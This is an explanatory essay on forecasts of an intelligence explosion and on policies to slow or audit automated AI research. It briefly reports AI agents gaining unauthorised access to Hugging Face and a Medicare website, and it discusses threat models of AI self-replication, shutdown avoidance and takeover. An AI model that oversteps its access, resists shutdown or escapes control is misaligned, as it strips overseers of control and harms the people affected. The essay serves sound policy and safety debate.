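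Suppose two people both give a 70% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will exist by 2028. One thinks people would then have a 5% chance of losing control, and the other thinks 60%. Their overall estimates of losing control this way are 3.5% and 42%. If the researcher arrives on time, the estimates rise to 5% and 60%. Their forecasts of the technology were equally accurate, but the second person's estimate of the risk is still 12 times the first's.

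Forecasters of test scores can also learn from their mistakes, because a new model comes out every few months and adds to a curve that already has many points. No comparable data exist on how often superintelligent systems escape human control. Alexander says researchers need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions, and the same is true of human forecasters.

The physicist Kaveh (2026) objects in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but two or three vague paragraphs on how the killing would happen. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent system kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that a system could hardly prepare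 a worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

This is a good objection to the story's date and to how confidently it is told. It is a weaker objection to the broader idea that people could lose control, because a system could become impossible to remove while relying on factories and power stations that people already run. Likewise, sceptics' accurate forecasts about jobs and economic growth are no evidence that they are right about control.

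### What happens when the two sides talk

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included doubts about explosive growth, most often because of limited computing power.

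Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Each group had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false, and academics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. One doctoral student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If both explanations are right, people in each place hear less disagreement than there is, and polling either group alone would be misleading.

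The reasons people gave are more informative than the totals, and the figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to talk. They found some invitees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts, so people who had never thought about the subject were unlikely to be included.

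In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100. The median estimate was 20% among the concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, and 0.12% among the sceptics, mostly superforecasters. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other.

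The institute then asked which questions, answerable by 2030, would most change participants' minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point on average. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face partly met this description, since they gained unauthorised access, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers to keep running.

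Much of the disagreement was about speed, since the two groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, for example through a large fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, which would leave time to correct mistakes. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others.

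In July 2025, members of the teams behind *AI 2027* and the normal technology thesis spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find hardly any. Their joint statement in *Asterisk* lists 11 points of agreement. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

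They also agreed that strong AGI, AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, would probably not arrive before 2029. That agreement has since weakened, because the *AI 2027* side now thinks AI of roughly that kind has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it does, their opponents will have been wrong by the standard they set in the statement. If 2029 begins without it, the November forecast will look like an overreaction to one report.

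### Proposals to slow down or prepare

Chan and colleagues want governments to start by gathering information. Companies would have to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their systems are improving, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and automated researchers. The spending figures would help settle whether chips limit the feedback loop. Outside experts could also test systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

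To limit the pace, Chan and colleagues suggest conditions companies would have to meet before continuing, including a cap on how much abilities may increase in a given period. They say governments could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs at data centres, but admit that such powers could be abused, for example by a government that slowed every company except its favourite.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a narrower request in July 2026. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Having the tools would not commit anyone to using them, so the request is easier to accept for people who doubt that an explosion is coming.

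In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, describes as a five-part vision for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

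A 90-day wait would allow about four such steps a year. If research ran ten times as fast, though, each wait would cover as much progress as used to take two and a half years. Sixty days is also only slightly longer than OpenAI took to discover that its agent had got into the Medicare website. The wait would do more good alongside the cap on growth that Chan and colleagues suggest.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies are using regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic could easily afford permanent evaluators, a start-up might not, and slowing everyone down suits a company that is ahead. But Anthropic would have to wait too, and Congress could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to companies with the most capable systems, as Chan and colleagues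 recommend for reporting. Amodei's motives don't determine whether the testing would work.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published pretraining loss in support of common limits, and it could also be the basis for such a limit. A company can measure loss during training, before a model can do anything in the world. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the gains from later training, so a limit on loss alone would encourage companies to make more of their progress in that later stage. Companies would also need to measure loss on a shared sample of text that none of them had trained on.

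The AI Futures Project wants far more delay. In July it proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Since November, Lifland and colleagues have called for an industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

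Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan emphasise reforming slow institutions and building resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. Much of this would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion happens. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack benefits whether the attacker is a superintelligence or a human hacker.

Each proposal has a cost if the view behind it is wrong:

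| Proposal | Cost if no explosion is coming | Weakness if one is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and outside audits | Staff time, and a risk of leaked trade secrets | A warning does nothing unless someone acts on it |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Somewhat later products, and an advantage for large companies | Each step could still be very large |
| Delay until 2040 | Years without new medicines and other benefits, and strong government powers that may outlast the need | One country or company that cheats could take the lead |
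| Resilience and institutional reform | Little, if the reforms are worth having anyway | Many reforms would take longer than the explosion |

The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study would judge a general pause very differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the pause. The pause would then be justified if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Halving the risk would lower it by ten percentage points on the concerned group's estimate but by only 0.06 on the sceptics', so the sceptics should reject the pause.

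A reporting rule that was a tenth as burdensome as the pause and removed a tenth of the risk would have to lower the risk by 0.01 points to be worthwhile. Even by the sceptics' estimate, it would lower it by 0.012 points. People who disagree enormously about the danger can therefore support the same modest measure. This result depends on the invented numbers. Someone who thinks extinction is ten thousand times as bad as a pause should support the pause even at the sceptics' odds, unless the pause would add to the danger by letting a less careful developer get ahead.

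### What both sides accept

The joint statement in Asterisk supports this reasoning, since most of its shared recommendations would take fairly little money or effort. Both teams want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned, and that nobody should let current AI run nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions by itself.

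Narayanan and Kapoor expect other means of control to keep working alongside alignment, even on much stronger systems. The *AI 2027* team expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it wants to stop development before then.

Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed also favoured some form of transparency, but were split over "red lines", abilities that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the "more decoupled" it becomes from the risk it is supposed to capture. A ban on scoring above 90% on some test is easy to enforce but may have little to do with danger. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is very hard to enforce. Another participant worried that a line set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

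Naam, who thinks an explosion is far off, calls transparency the most basic safety policy and criticises Anthropic for releasing less than OpenAI does. People who think one is close want the same figures released. Anthropic says it redacted parts of METR's report because the details could help other developers. That reason deserves some weight, since publishing the details could speed up a race that worries both sides, but it only justifies keeping them from competitors. A government agency or an auditor bound to secrecy could still see them and tell the public whether the company's conclusions are sound.
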